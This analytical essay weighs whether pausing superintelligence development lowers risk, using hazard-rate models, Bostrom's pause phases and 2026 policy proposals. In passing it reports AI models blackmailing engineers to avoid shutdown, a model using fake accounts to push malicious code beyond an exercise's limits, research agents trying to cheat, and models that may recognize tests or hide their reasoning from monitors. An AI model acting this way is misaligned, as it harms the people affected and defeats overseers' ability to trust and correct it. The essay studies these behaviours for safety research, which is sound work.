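AI could also lower λ before superintelligence arrives, and the best evidence comes from software. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier model two Firefox versions before. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a repair tool for businesses, its customers patched over 2,100 flaws. They could work quickly because they were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers.

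Defenders have a lasting advantage against cyberattacks, because a flaw stays fixed once everyone has installed the patch, and developers can search new programs for flaws before releasing them. The danger from cyberattacks may therefore peak and then fall below its old level. The same applies to cryptography if the move to the new standards is complete before attackers catch up.

The case that AI would reduce biological risks is weaker. AI may design vaccines faster, but it would also need to shorten testing and manufacturing to make them available much sooner. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days in January 2020, but American regulators authorized it only in December, after trials. Better forecasting with AI could reduce the risk of war by helping leaders see that an attack would fail or that a rival was not preparing one, but it could also help a government choose the best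 moment to strike.

The number of software flaws that people discover can't show whether attackers or defenders are winning, because it would rise in either case. A better measure is the share of flaws that attackers use before most users have installed a fix. If that share falls while models improve, defense is winning. VulnCheck found that two of 442 flaws had been exploited, which is encouraging, but people who keep their discoveries private do not report them to a catalog.

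For biology, someone could repeat the laboratory trial with current models. The forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed expected only 7% of the AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat. If 25% succeeded, against 5% without AI, the median forecast for a major human-caused outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% a year. The trial result would need to be compared with how long it takes to go from a new pathogen's genetic sequence to vaccinating most people. If that time stayed the same while novices got much better at making viruses, biological risk would be rising.

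Military and political risks are harder to track. More false alarms or accidental clashes between nuclear powers would be a bad sign, but governments keep many of these secret. It is easier to see whether those powers promise to leave launch decisions to people, and whether they let anyone check. The main indicator for seizures of power is how many people could still stop an illegal order as armies and police forces replace staff with AI.

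## Whether extra time makes the transition safer

Researchers have tried to estimate the background hazard, λ, but nobody has measured the rate of safety progress, s, the proportional fall in launch risk per year of waiting. The 10% a year in most of the earlier examples was an assumption, and McAleese's one percentage point a year was a guess. AI developers have clearly learned to fix particular faults in their models, but it is much less clear whether this makes superintelligence safer to launch.

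### What a year could bring

People who want to delay superintelligence usually want more time for alignment research. A year's delay could also bring better tests, stronger institutions and better evidence about how hard alignment is.

Better tests lower the launch risk even if they leave the systems unchanged, because developers can hold back a system that fails. Suppose 20% of candidate systems would cause a catastrophe, and a test catches half of these and never fails a safe one. Out of 100 systems, 90 pass and 10 of those are dangerous, so the launch risk falls to about 11%. But if a dangerous system can recognize the test and behave well during it, passing is weak evidence of safety.

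A company under pressure from rivals may ignore a bad result unless a law or an agreement stops it. Laws tend to change more slowly than technology, which scholars of regulation call the "pacing problem". Winter and Bullock write in *Radical Optionality* that this leaves governments with a dilemma, because acting early may lock in bad rules and waiting may lose them the chance to act. They think governments should now start building the capacity to respond, even though nobody knows yet which rules will be needed.

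Evidence about the difficulty of alignment can be valuable even if it makes no system safer. Suppose that alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a launch risk of 2%, or hard, with a launch risk of 38%. The average risk is 20%, so launching now has an 80% chance of success. If a year of study revealed which case was true, developers could then launch if alignment was easy, or keep working if it was hard, say for 50 years, until the risk was down to 10%. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, their chance of success would be 92%, compared with 89% if they waited 50 years in both cases.

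### Why the time might be wasted

Scher and colleagues want a halt to last until researchers solve the main problems of alignment, which could take decades. They argue that developers have not solved far easier problems. Users can still trick models into breaking their rules, and models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite developers' efforts to prevent it. This is a good reason to think that the launch risk is high today. It is weaker evidence that the risk would fall quickly during a halt, because each year of research may achieve less when the problem is harder.

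Research done before the relevant systems exist may not apply to them. For example, Anthropic's Claude 4 models, acting as agents in fictional scenarios, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) traces this mainly to a gap in the safety training, nearly all of which consisted of conversations in which the model could not use tools. That had been enough for chatbots, but it did not prepare the models to act on their own. Part of the remedy was to add descriptions of tools to the same training exercises, which substantially reduced the misbehavior even though the tools were of no use for the tasks. Researchers could find this out only once they had agents to study.

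Whole research programs can also turn out to be less useful than expected. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that 100 to 200 people work full time on figuring out how AI models work internally. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025 that it had moved away from ambitious work of this kind towards problems where it could check its progress. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has made a similar change and now concentrates on work likely to help within 6 to 18 months, including investigations of why models misbehaved. The older research was not necessarily wasted, since investigating misbehavior depends on knowing how to look inside a model, but the number of years people spend on safety research is a poor measure of how much safer AI becomes.

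Extra time may also go into making AI more capable. On one view, launch risk depends on the ratio of safety work to capability work, so extra years help only if they raise that ratio. In the EA Forum model of risk compensation, for example, a system's safety depends only on the ratio C/S. Suppose the launch risk is 20%. If safety work grows 10% a year faster than capability, the risk falls to about 18% in the first year. If both grow at the same rate, the risk stays at 20% however long developers wait. A chip shortage that slowed both kinds of work equally would therefore delay the launch without making it safer, whereas with a limit on capability alone, each year of safety research would reduce the risk.

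Institutions can improve or decay during a delay. Outside scrutiny of Anthropic increased in 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had to rely on the company's written account of its risks. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published two weeks later, METR staff spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic with access to internal data. However, METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

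Rules that a company sets for itself also depend on how well it can tell when they apply. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's document, notes that Anthropic went eleven months without noticing a gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse. A longer delay would leave more time to correct such mistakes, but a war or a change of government could undo any agreements in the meantime.

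### Learning before an irreversible step

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how fast to adopt a technology that might turn out to be dangerous. Every sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose output grows faster. Society initially assigns a probability μ to the new technology having disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster arrives at a constant rate r per year. When it arrives, each sector that has switched has a chance η of being unable to switch back, and the damage it suffers is proportional to how powerful the technology has become.

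If the damage would outweigh the technology's benefits, a sector should switch only when

immediate gain > μ × r × η × loss from being stuck.

The loss from being stuck with the new technology is the value of all the output the sector could have produced with the old one, plus the harm it will now suffer, minus the value of what it still produces. Future years count for less than present ones. If sectors could always switch back, η would be zero, and it would make sense to adopt the technology as soon as it was more productive.

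Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that the technology is disastrous. In the model, the odds that it is, μ/(1 − μ), shrink by the factor exp(−rt) after t such years. With a starting probability μ of 20% and a disaster rate r of 10% a year, the probability falls to about 8% after ten years and 3% after twenty. Under fairly weak conditions, the best policy is therefore to start slowly, with the least dangerous sectors, and speed up as the probability falls.

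If the possible damage is large, a technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly, because its power to do harm also grows faster. Its future benefits also become so large that a short delay sacrifices little by comparison, while a disaster could spoil all of them. Private firms will adopt the technology too early if they bear only part of the damage. A tax tailored to each sector could correct this, and if that is impractical, governments could ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

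Acemoglu and Lensman's model gives a good reason to value information before an irreversible step, but one of its assumptions does not fit superintelligence. They assume that the disaster is just as likely to arrive when few sectors use the technology as when many do, so people learn simply by watching. They defend this assumption by noting that people can gradually recognize many kinds of misuse before a technology is widespread. That is reasonable for disinformation or cyberattacks, but not for a danger that appears only at launch, because twenty years without launching superintelligence would be no evidence that launching it was safe. Researchers would have to learn from weaker systems instead, and those may not behave in the same way.

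The model also has no background hazard, so the only downside of waiting is lost output. Adding a hazard that the technology could end would favor faster adoption. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, raises a different objection, finding that in many cases it works better to make firms liable for harm after it happens than to restrict them beforehand. Liability could work for recoverable disasters, but after an unrecoverable one, no court would exist to award damages and perhaps nobody would be left to receive them.

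### What researchers have learned from recent models

The strongest evidence that time helps comes from Anthropic's work to reduce the blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues first tried the obvious remedy, training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations. This lowered the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more of these examples it fell to about 1%.

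A less direct method worked just as well with about one twenty-eighth as much training text. It used examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. This training changed how the AI acted when it faced a dilemma itself. The model also behaved better in a broader audit than one trained on near-copies of the test. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, together with stories about AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

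Anthropic did all this in about a year from first reporting the problem. If launch risk fell as quickly as the misbehavior did, from 22% to 1% in a year, s would be about 300% a year. But a lower score on one test can overstate how much safer a model has become. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike those in its training, it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

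In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that the results of alignment training depend on which documents a model was trained on beforehand. They first trained two models on documents describing different sets of principles, then gave both the same alignment training, and the models ended up with different values. Researchers could use this to control how training carries over to new situations, though it also means a method that worked on one model may work differently on another.

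In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some methods carry over to new situations and others do not. But if poor generalization is still common after a year of such work, researchers cannot assume that methods that pass today's tests will also work on superintelligence.

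Developers often look for bad intentions in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but this check is getting less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If new models like these appeared during a year of delay, researchers could end the year with better training methods but less ability to tell whether those methods had worked.

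An apparent improvement in models' behavior can be hard to explain. The UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network while the model had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. The improvement would be evidence of a positive s if better training made the models safer, but not if they behaved better because they realized they were being tested.

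Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in 2026. This doesn't mean that s is negative, because the rating covers Anthropic's current models, whereas p is the risk of launching superintelligence. More capable models can become more dangerous while researchers are learning how to make a later launch safer. Jurkovic and colleagues at METR agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models could not yet do enough harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards, and considered its evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence. If they are right, the low rating will be harder to defend as capabilities grow.

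The Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger reached a similar view of the longer term in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He thought that most current models were fairly well aligned but was very worried about future ones. Success with models that people can still check may not carry over to models whose work they can't follow. If most of the launch risk comes from those later models, fixing every fault researchers know of today would still leave s close to zero.

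### Whether safety research keeps pace

AI now does much of the work of improving AI, so a year of development brings more progress than it used to. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the speed-up was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

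The effect on launch risk depends on whether safety research speeds up as much as capability research. Suppose superintelligence was four years away at the old pace, and safety research was reducing a 20% launch risk by 10% a year. The risk at launch would have been 13.4%. If capability research doubles in speed, superintelligence is two years away. The launch risk is then 16.4% if safety research continues at its old speed, and 13.4% if it also doubles in speed.

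Safety researchers can use the same AI tools, and might gain more from them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that capability research also needs computing power for experiments and training, which AI assistance does not directly increase. To double the overall pace, AI must therefore have made the researchers' own work much faster, by about ten times on Cotra's rough estimate. Safety research that depended mostly on thinking and coding, and little on computing power, could more than double in speed.

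The best test so far of AI doing safety research is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten common faults in AI models, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around a model's rules. The agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on small models. Their methods reduced all ten faults without measurably weakening the models. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

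On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. Six experienced safety researchers, given up to eight hours each, closed 20% on average. The comparison favors the agents, because they could try more than 150 methods in a run, while the researchers could not revise their proposals after seeing the results. The best human proposal came much closer than the average one to the best AI method.

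In a more realistic experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours fixing an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its usual alignment training. Sonnet closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus Anthropic released. Anthropic calculates that the winning method was about 15,000 times more efficient than its usual procedure. Weaker AI would need to achieve results like this to help align its successors. However, Anthropic did not check whether the improvements would survive extended training on other tasks. A monitor also caught the research agents trying to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts.

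Chen and colleagues chose faults that public benchmarks can measure, and they explain that this makes automation safer because an agent's bad ideas get bad scores. For problems without a reliable score, such as finding out what a model knows but does not reveal, people have to judge the agent's work themselves and may miss its mistakes. Capability research has plenty of reliable scores, such as whether a model solves a programming problem. AI assistance may therefore speed up capability research and the easier parts of safety research, while the parts of safety research that matter most for superintelligence fall behind.

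There is no comparable evidence that AI has sped up those harder parts. Mowshowitz (2026), summarizing METR's findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop capability research from accelerating further. Developers can still choose to slow down. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some training in 2026 to improve safety after a series of incidents.

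### Measuring s

To measure s, researchers would have to separate the effect of better safety methods from the effect of more capable models. They could take one untrained model and align several copies, each with the best methods of a different year. An independent team could then test the copies for serious faults in situations the developers had not seen. If the copy aligned with 2027 methods had 10% fewer serious faults than the 2026 copy, safety research would have made measurable progress. Repeating the experiment on larger models would show whether the improvement shrank as capabilities grew.

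The experiment would work only if models could not tell they were being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that models can tell among the weaknesses of its own assessment, along with the chance that a model's abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale. Researchers would also need to know how the number of faults relates to the chance of a catastrophe. Cotra thinks the science of these risks is too immature to have settled ways to measure whether an AI might try to escape human control, so she wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible for other scientists to check their conclusions.

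Forecasters could provide an easier estimate. The 2022 tournament asked for the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, which depends on both when superintelligence arrives and how dangerous it is. Asking for the risk of a launch in each of two specific years would separate these factors. If the median answers were 20% for a launch in 2028 and 12% for one in 2033, the implied s would be about 10% a year. This estimate would still be opinion, but it would bear directly on s.

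The table shows how much depends on the answer. It applies the break-even rule to a launch risk that starts at 20%, with a background hazard of 0.1% or 0.5% a year. The rates are continuous, so 50% a year means the launch risk falls by 39% in the first year, and 300% means it falls by 95%.

| Rate of safety progress per year | Best wait at 0.1% hazard | Chance of success | Best wait at 0.5% hazard | Chance of success |
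|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | none | 80% | none | 80% |
| 2% | 72 years | 89% | none | 80% |
| 10% | 30 years | 96% | 14 years | 89% |
| 50% | 9 years | 99% | 6 years | 96% |
| 300% | 2 years | 99.8% | 1.6 years | 99% |

At the lower hazard, waiting at least two years is best for every rate from 2% to 300%, so developers can know they should wait with only a rough estimate of s. They need a much better estimate to decide how long to wait. At the higher hazard, they can't be sure they should wait at all if progress might be as slow as 2% a year.

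Not knowing s may matter less than these differences suggest. Suppose s is equally likely to be 20% or 1%, and the hazard is 0.1%. Developers who knew s would wait 18 years if it were 20% and 79 years if it were 1%, and would succeed 91% of the time on average. Developers who never found out would do best to wait about 25 years, and would succeed 90% of the time.

The rule treats s as fixed, so it favors an immediate launch when s is close to zero. But s depends partly on what people do. Developers could move researchers and computing power from capability work to safety, and governments could limit how fast capabilities grow. With a hazard of 0.1%, raising s from 0.3% to 10% would increase the best achievable chance of success from 80% to 96%, far more than any choice of launch date could achieve at the lower rate.

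## The timing and form of a pause

A year's delay may improve safety much more at one stage of AI development than at another, because researchers can learn only a limited amount about superintelligence before anyone can build it. The value of a delay also depends on whether development later resumes gradually or all at once, and on who takes part, since rivals may overtake a company that stops alone.

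### Pausing early or late

Binder's rule is easiest to use if launch risk falls at a steady rate. Bostrom lets the rate change and divides the time before a launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers have a system they could launch as superintelligence. Until then, safety researchers have only weaker systems and theory to work with, so he assumes moderate progress that lowers launch risk by 5% or 10% a year.

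Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between having the system and launching it. Researchers can now examine the real system under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their own work. Bostrom expects a burst of progress that fades as they run out of easy problems. In his examples, launch risk falls at these rates:

- 70% a year for the first 0.3 years (3.6 months)
- 25% a year for the next year
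- 5% or 10% a year for the next five years
- 2% a year after that.

With the 5% rate in the third stage, a launch risk of 20% would fall to 14% after 3.6 months, 10% after 1.3 years and 8% after 6.3 years.

The table shows some of the pauses Bostrom found to be best. Launch risk falls by 10% a year during Phase 1 and the third stage of the pause. The percentages at the top are the risk of launching today.

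| Time until the system exists | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 4.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 years | 1.5 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 3.0 years |
| 10 years | none | 3.6 months | 1.0 year | 1.3 years |
| 20 years | none | none | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

These pauses are short partly because Bostrom sought to maximize the length and quality of the lives of people alive today, rather than civilization's chance of survival. In his model, about 2.5% of these people die each year, and later years of life count for less. Danger during the pause shortens it further. If the death rate doubled once the system existed, the 4.1-year pause in the table would shrink to 1.3 years.

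If the goal is the survival of civilization, the same burst can justify a much longer pause. For a system that is available now, with a launch risk of 20%, a background hazard of 0.1% a year and the slower third stage, the best pause is about 33 years, which gives a 92% chance of success. Launching at once gives 80%, and a pause of 1.3 years gives 89%, so about three quarters of the benefit comes from that short pause. With a hazard of 0.5% a year, the best pause is about four and a half years.

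Bostrom also considers hurrying through Phase 1 to reach the burst sooner, and sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the system is five years away and the risk of launching today is 20%, he finds that the best plan would be to build it immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years.

The survival calculation supports only the second half of that advice. If developers skip the five years of Phase 1 and pause for 1.3 years, their chance of success is 89%. If they take the five years, with launch risk falling by 10% a year, and then pause for 1.3 years, their chance of success is 93%. The case for hurrying through Phase 1 depends on counting the people who would die in the meantime.

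### Whether there would be a burst

Bostrom gives reasons to expect a burst, but he chose its size and length for illustration, and those choices largely determine the results. Pauses of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years recur in his tables because he assumed that progress would slow down at those points. If launch risk fell by only 5% a year throughout, a pause of 1.3 years would lower it from 20% to 18.7%, rather than to 10%.

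Recent experience gives the idea some support. Anthropic's researchers could trace and reduce their models' blackmail only once they had agents to study. But those models were too weak for a mistake to be irreversible. A superintelligence might escape while researchers were testing it, in which case building it would have amounted to launching it. If half of a 20% risk came from building and testing the system, a 1.3-year pause afterwards would lower the total only to about 15%.

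There may also be no clear moment when researchers first have "the real system". Bostrom acknowledges that superintelligence could arrive through many small advances, though he expects the same tradeoffs to apply. If developers released a better model every few months, each might bring its own small burst of learning, and some of what researchers learned from one model would not apply to the next.

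Even if the burst is real, it could be too short to solve alignment. Rodriguez and Cox, describing a plan to delay superintelligence by many years, write that alignment is probably solvable but not in three months. The fastest stage of Bostrom's burst lasts about that long.

### Letting test results decide

Developers would not know the launch risk as precisely as these calculations assume. In a second model, Bostrom supposes that the risk when the system first exists is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Safety work then lowers it on the same schedule as before. Each time the risk has fallen by another fifth, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. For example, a system with an 80% risk fails four times out of five.

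The first test comes after about ten weeks, when the average risk across the seven possibilities has fallen from 50% to 40%. Researchers should lower their estimate to 24% if the system passes and raise it to 64% if it fails. The best plan is therefore a rule for choosing when to launch based on the results so far, instead of a date fixed in advance.

Without tests, the best plan for a system available now, with 10% progress in the third stage, is to launch after 6.3 years whatever the true risk. With tests, the average wait is 1.6 years if the risk started at 1% and 6.1 years if it started at 99%. Across all seven possibilities, tests bring the launch forward by about two years and raise the average risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%. By Bostrom's measure, the time saved is worth more than the added risk, but someone who cared only about survival would wait longer.

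Tests can also lengthen a pause. If the system is five years away, they raise the average pause from 1.5 years to three and cut the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%.

Bostrom assumed fairly weak tests, which can pick out a terrible system but can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% risk. He was more optimistic about deception, because his model leaves out systems that recognize tests and behave well only during them. The rule also requires developers to keep waiting after a failure, even if a rival is about to launch.

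### The overhang argument

A pause could make the eventual launch more dangerous by allowing an overhang to build up. The argument has four steps:

1. AI improves through more computing power and better algorithms.
2. A pause stops developers from training more powerful models, but companies keep making chips and researchers keep improving algorithms.
3. When the pause ends, developers can jump to a far more powerful model, skipping the ones that would have come in between.
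4. Nobody has had a chance to learn from those intermediate models, so the jump is riskier than steady progress would have been.

If hardware and algorithms each doubled effective computing power every year, developers could train a model with the equivalent of 64 times as much computing power after a three-year pause. If safety research cut the remaining launch risk by 10% a year, a 20% risk would fall to about 15% over the same period. The pause would still do harm if the jump in computing power made the launch more than about a third riskier, because that would outweigh the gain from safety research.

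The second step is weaker than it looks, because companies buy many of their chips to train better models. If nobody could train them, demand would fall and manufacturers would build fewer factories. Algorithms would improve more slowly too, since researchers need large experiments to check their ideas. The supply of chips would probably keep growing, because people would still need them to run existing models.

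The fourth step assumes that steady progress gives people time to learn. Now that AI speeds up AI research, the intermediate models might follow one another too quickly for people to learn from them. Each model would also bring its own dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and without a pause the world would have less time to prepare for them. A sudden jump in capability after ten years of safety research might be safer than rapid but steady progress with hardly any such research.

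Governments could also avoid the jump by raising the limit on training a little at a time, but only while they still controlled the pause. If an agreement collapsed because one country cheated, everyone might rush to use the hardware and algorithms they had saved up. Overhang is therefore a stronger objection to a fragile pause than to one that governments can end gradually.

### Who stops

The leading developer could pause alone and use up some of its lead. Bostrom finds this option relatively attractive because it needs no new enforcement authority and ends when a competitor catches up. If the case for caution were strong enough, the competitor might agree to stop too. However, Bostrom thinks that it is unclear who is ahead and that the lead is only a few months.

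A national moratorium would also stop the leader's domestic rivals. Bostrom thinks it could last longer than it should, particularly if it came from a political movement that made the idea of superintelligence shameful. A government could instead allow any launch that met a safety standard. This might be better in theory, but officials would struggle to write a precise enough standard.

Foreign competitors would still limit the time gained to about six months, which is how long Scher and colleagues expect the nearest Chinese company to need to catch up. If those months came during Bostrom's burst of faster safety progress, they could cut a 20% launch risk to 13%. If safety progress stayed at 10% a year, they would cut it only to 19%. After catching up with today's best models, the Chinese company could still need much longer to launch a superintelligence.

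An international halt could last longest. Bostrom also describes a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors check that their biggest AI data centers are idle. Such an agreement could help if the two countries were so close that neither had a lead that would let it pause alone.

### The MIRI proposal

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long studied the dangers of superintelligence, propose an international halt that could last for decades. It would depend on a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries would need to bring in others, because an agreement that bound only them might gain just a couple of years before someone else caught up.

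The proposed ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations is strict enough to have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about four times that many. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of advanced AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would search for hidden chips using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections. Inspectors would at first need physical access to the chips, though tamper-resistant devices might later do some of their work.

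The MIRI researchers acknowledge that the agreement would give up many benefits of AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and end the American lead. Inspections could also leak secrets. The researchers do not think the political will for such an agreement exists yet, but they want a plan ready in case it appears.

The MIRI researchers' halt would begin before AI could automate AI research, during what Bostrom calls Phase 1. Bostrom thinks a pause is more valuable once the system exists, and he warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again. The MIRI researchers think the hardest alignment problems will appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are right, waiting until the system exists before pausing could be fatal.

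The world could also pause twice. Suppose that launch risk starts at 20% and the background hazard is 0.1% a year. The chance of success is 89% with a 1.3-year pause at the end and Bostrom's burst. Adding a 30-year halt beforehand raises it to 95% if research during the halt cuts the launch risk by 5% a year, but doesn't raise it if research cuts the risk by only 1% a year.

MIRI's researchers would start from a much higher launch risk. If it were 90%, the short pause alone would still leave it at 47%, even with the burst. A short pause can therefore look sufficient to someone who thinks alignment is moderately hard but not to someone who thinks it is very hard.

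### How a pause could backfire

A pause could push AI development into secret or military projects. Bostrom warns that a ban with an exemption for national security might produce more destructive uses, less public oversight and less competent alignment work. The MIRI researchers reply that large AI projects are hard to hide because they need thousands of specialized chips that few companies can make. The limits they propose would also apply to governments. Their reply is strongest for the first few years, because better algorithms would later let a secret project use fewer chips, and inspectors would find new algorithms harder to detect than chips.

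Enforcing a pause could also start a conflict. One country might accuse another of cheating, or attack a data center it believed was illegal. Scher and colleagues propose letting the United States and China each gather their own evidence, so that neither has to trust the other. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), an earlier research agenda from MIRI, rates the risk of war as low under an international halt, but high if the United States races to dominate AI or if countries hold one another back by threatening sabotage.

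These ratings come from people who favor a halt, and they may underestimate the danger of one that breaks down. If disputes over enforcement doubled the background hazard from 0.1% to 0.2% a year, the chance of surviving a 30-year halt would fall by about three percentage points. A race could also raise the hazard, though probably for fewer years.

The halt might also never end. In a 2023 interview, Bostrom worried that fear of AI could lead to a "permafrost" in which nobody ever built superintelligence, though he considered this unlikely. His 2026 paper describes how this could happen without anyone planning it. When the launch date arrived, the people in charge might prefer to wait a little longer, and years later their successors might do the same. Competition would normally prevent this, but an international body with sole control over the date would have no competitors.

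Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that overshooting is a real risk, but far smaller than the risk of doing too little. He added that MIRI's leaders would regard never building such AI as a catastrophe. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a commentary on the interview and the reactions to it, puts the chance that humanity never builds it at between 1% and 10%, assuming that building it is not too difficult and civilization lasts at least a few more decades.

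Probabilities in that range could determine whether a halt is worthwhile. In the example of two pauses, the 30-year halt raised the chance of success from 89% to 95%. If a permanent halt counts as a failure, a chance of more than about 6% that the halt never ends would cancel this gain. If the launch risk starts at 90%, that chance would have to exceed 39%. So Bostrom and Bensinger could agree on how likely a permanent halt is and still disagree about whether to risk one. Counting a permanent halt as a failure is pessimistic, since civilization might find another way to become safe.

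### Proposals in late 2026

Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The United States and China would agree to a slowdown that each could verify, and several companies in different countries would advance gradually. The companies would publish almost everything except the models themselves, so that outsiders could check their work. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the plan includes a pause in the mid-2030s, once AI outperforms top experts, and this pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. The plan therefore tries to combine a slow Phase 1 with a long pause at high capability.

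Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause on September 3. Later that month, he and other lawmakers presented a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a federal department of AI, as Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. A permanent ban removes any chance that superintelligence will end the background risks, so a ban makes sense for long-run survival only if launching superintelligence would remain too dangerous or the world could become safe without it.

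Company leaders have asked for something milder. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk were among those who welcomed Amodei's September call for slower progress. Karpf (2026) objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the industry should not be allowed to regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race. A company in the lead has an obvious interest in rules that slow its competitors.

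Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic then put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment and other projects. If safety work reduces launch risk by a tenth each year, a six-week delay would lower a 20% risk only to 19.8%. Moving the staff could matter more, because it might speed up safety progress.

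Amodei still considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. However, he wants the law to block models above certain capability levels unless safety and security have improved to match (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). On the same day, November 30, OpenAI proposed that leading developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards worked before crossing each new threshold, and the limits could loosen as confidence grew (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

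Both proposals resemble Bostrom's testing model because evidence would determine how long developers waited. They would also avoid some of the problems of a fixed pause, which can end before the system is safe or continue after it has become safe. But they depend on tests that can detect a dangerous system and on someone with the power to stop a company whose system fails them. If each company judged its own results, the one most willing to take risks could still determine how fast development went.

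## Faster growth and total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that slowing technology as a whole is often not safer, because it can prolong exposure to dangerous technologies that already exist. This conflicts with an assumption behind the case for a pause, that slower progress is safer. In the December 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and could easily be high.

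If we treat technology as a single quantity that rises over time, the effect of faster growth on total risk depends on whether the danger comes from having technologies, which is a state risk, or from developing them, which is a transition risk.

### Risk from the level of technology

In the simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. A higher level may be more dangerous because more people can engineer pathogens, or less dangerous because vaccines are better. Civilization passes through every level once, and the growth rate determines only how long it spends at each.

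Trammell and Aschenbrenner add up the hazard rate over levels of technology instead of over time:

cumulative risk = ∫ δ(A) × (1/Ȧ) dA.

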